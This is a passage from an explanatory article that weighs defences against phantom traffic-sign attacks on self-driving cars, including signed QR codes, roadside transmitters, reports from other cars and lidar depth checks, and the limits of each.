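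A signed code would be the strictest check. Nassi and colleagues propose putting a QR code on each sign, containing the sign's meaning, its location and data that proves it is authentic. An attacker can't create a valid code without the road authority's secret key but can copy one from another sign. The car can detect the copy from the location in the code, unless the attacker also sends the car false GPS signals. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

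A more basic difficulty is that the camera may not be able to read the code. A digital signature takes up about 64 bytes, or about 100 with the sign's meaning and location. A QR code that holds that much is 37 squares wide, so if it measured 20 cm across, each square would be 5.4 mm wide. A camera that needs two pixels per square and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels could read it from only 2.7 m away, by which time a roadside sign may be out of view. The General Motors research camera, with its much longer focal length, could read it from about 12.5 m. Every sign in the country would also need a code before cars could safely ignore signs without one.

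Radio transmitters on signs would avoid the problem of small print. On the project page, Nassi and colleagues expect that communication between vehicles and their surroundings might limit phantom attacks but wouldn't end them. This seems right while some signs lack transmitters, because the car must still rely on its camera for those.

Reports from other cars would be most useful against brief images. If 20 cars passed a billboard in the last ten minutes and none reported a stop sign, a sudden stop sign there is suspicious. For a printed advertisement, the reports could make matters worse. Cars with the same camera would probably all make the same mistake, and the database would then contain 20 reports of a lottery number as a traffic sign. *bAdvertisement* also notes that the method needs a constant internet connection and is open to false reports.

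Depth sensors would work best against projections. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would find a wall or a tree where the camera reports a sign. Real traffic signs are flat plates, so flatness alone would not expose a printed fake, although *bAdvertisement* suggests that it would. A check for a separate plate of the right size and shape would reject a speed limit printed on a large advertisement. A solid counterfeit sign would pass, as the researchers point out. GhostBusters and most drivers would probably accept it too if it stood on an ordinary post and showed a plausible limit.
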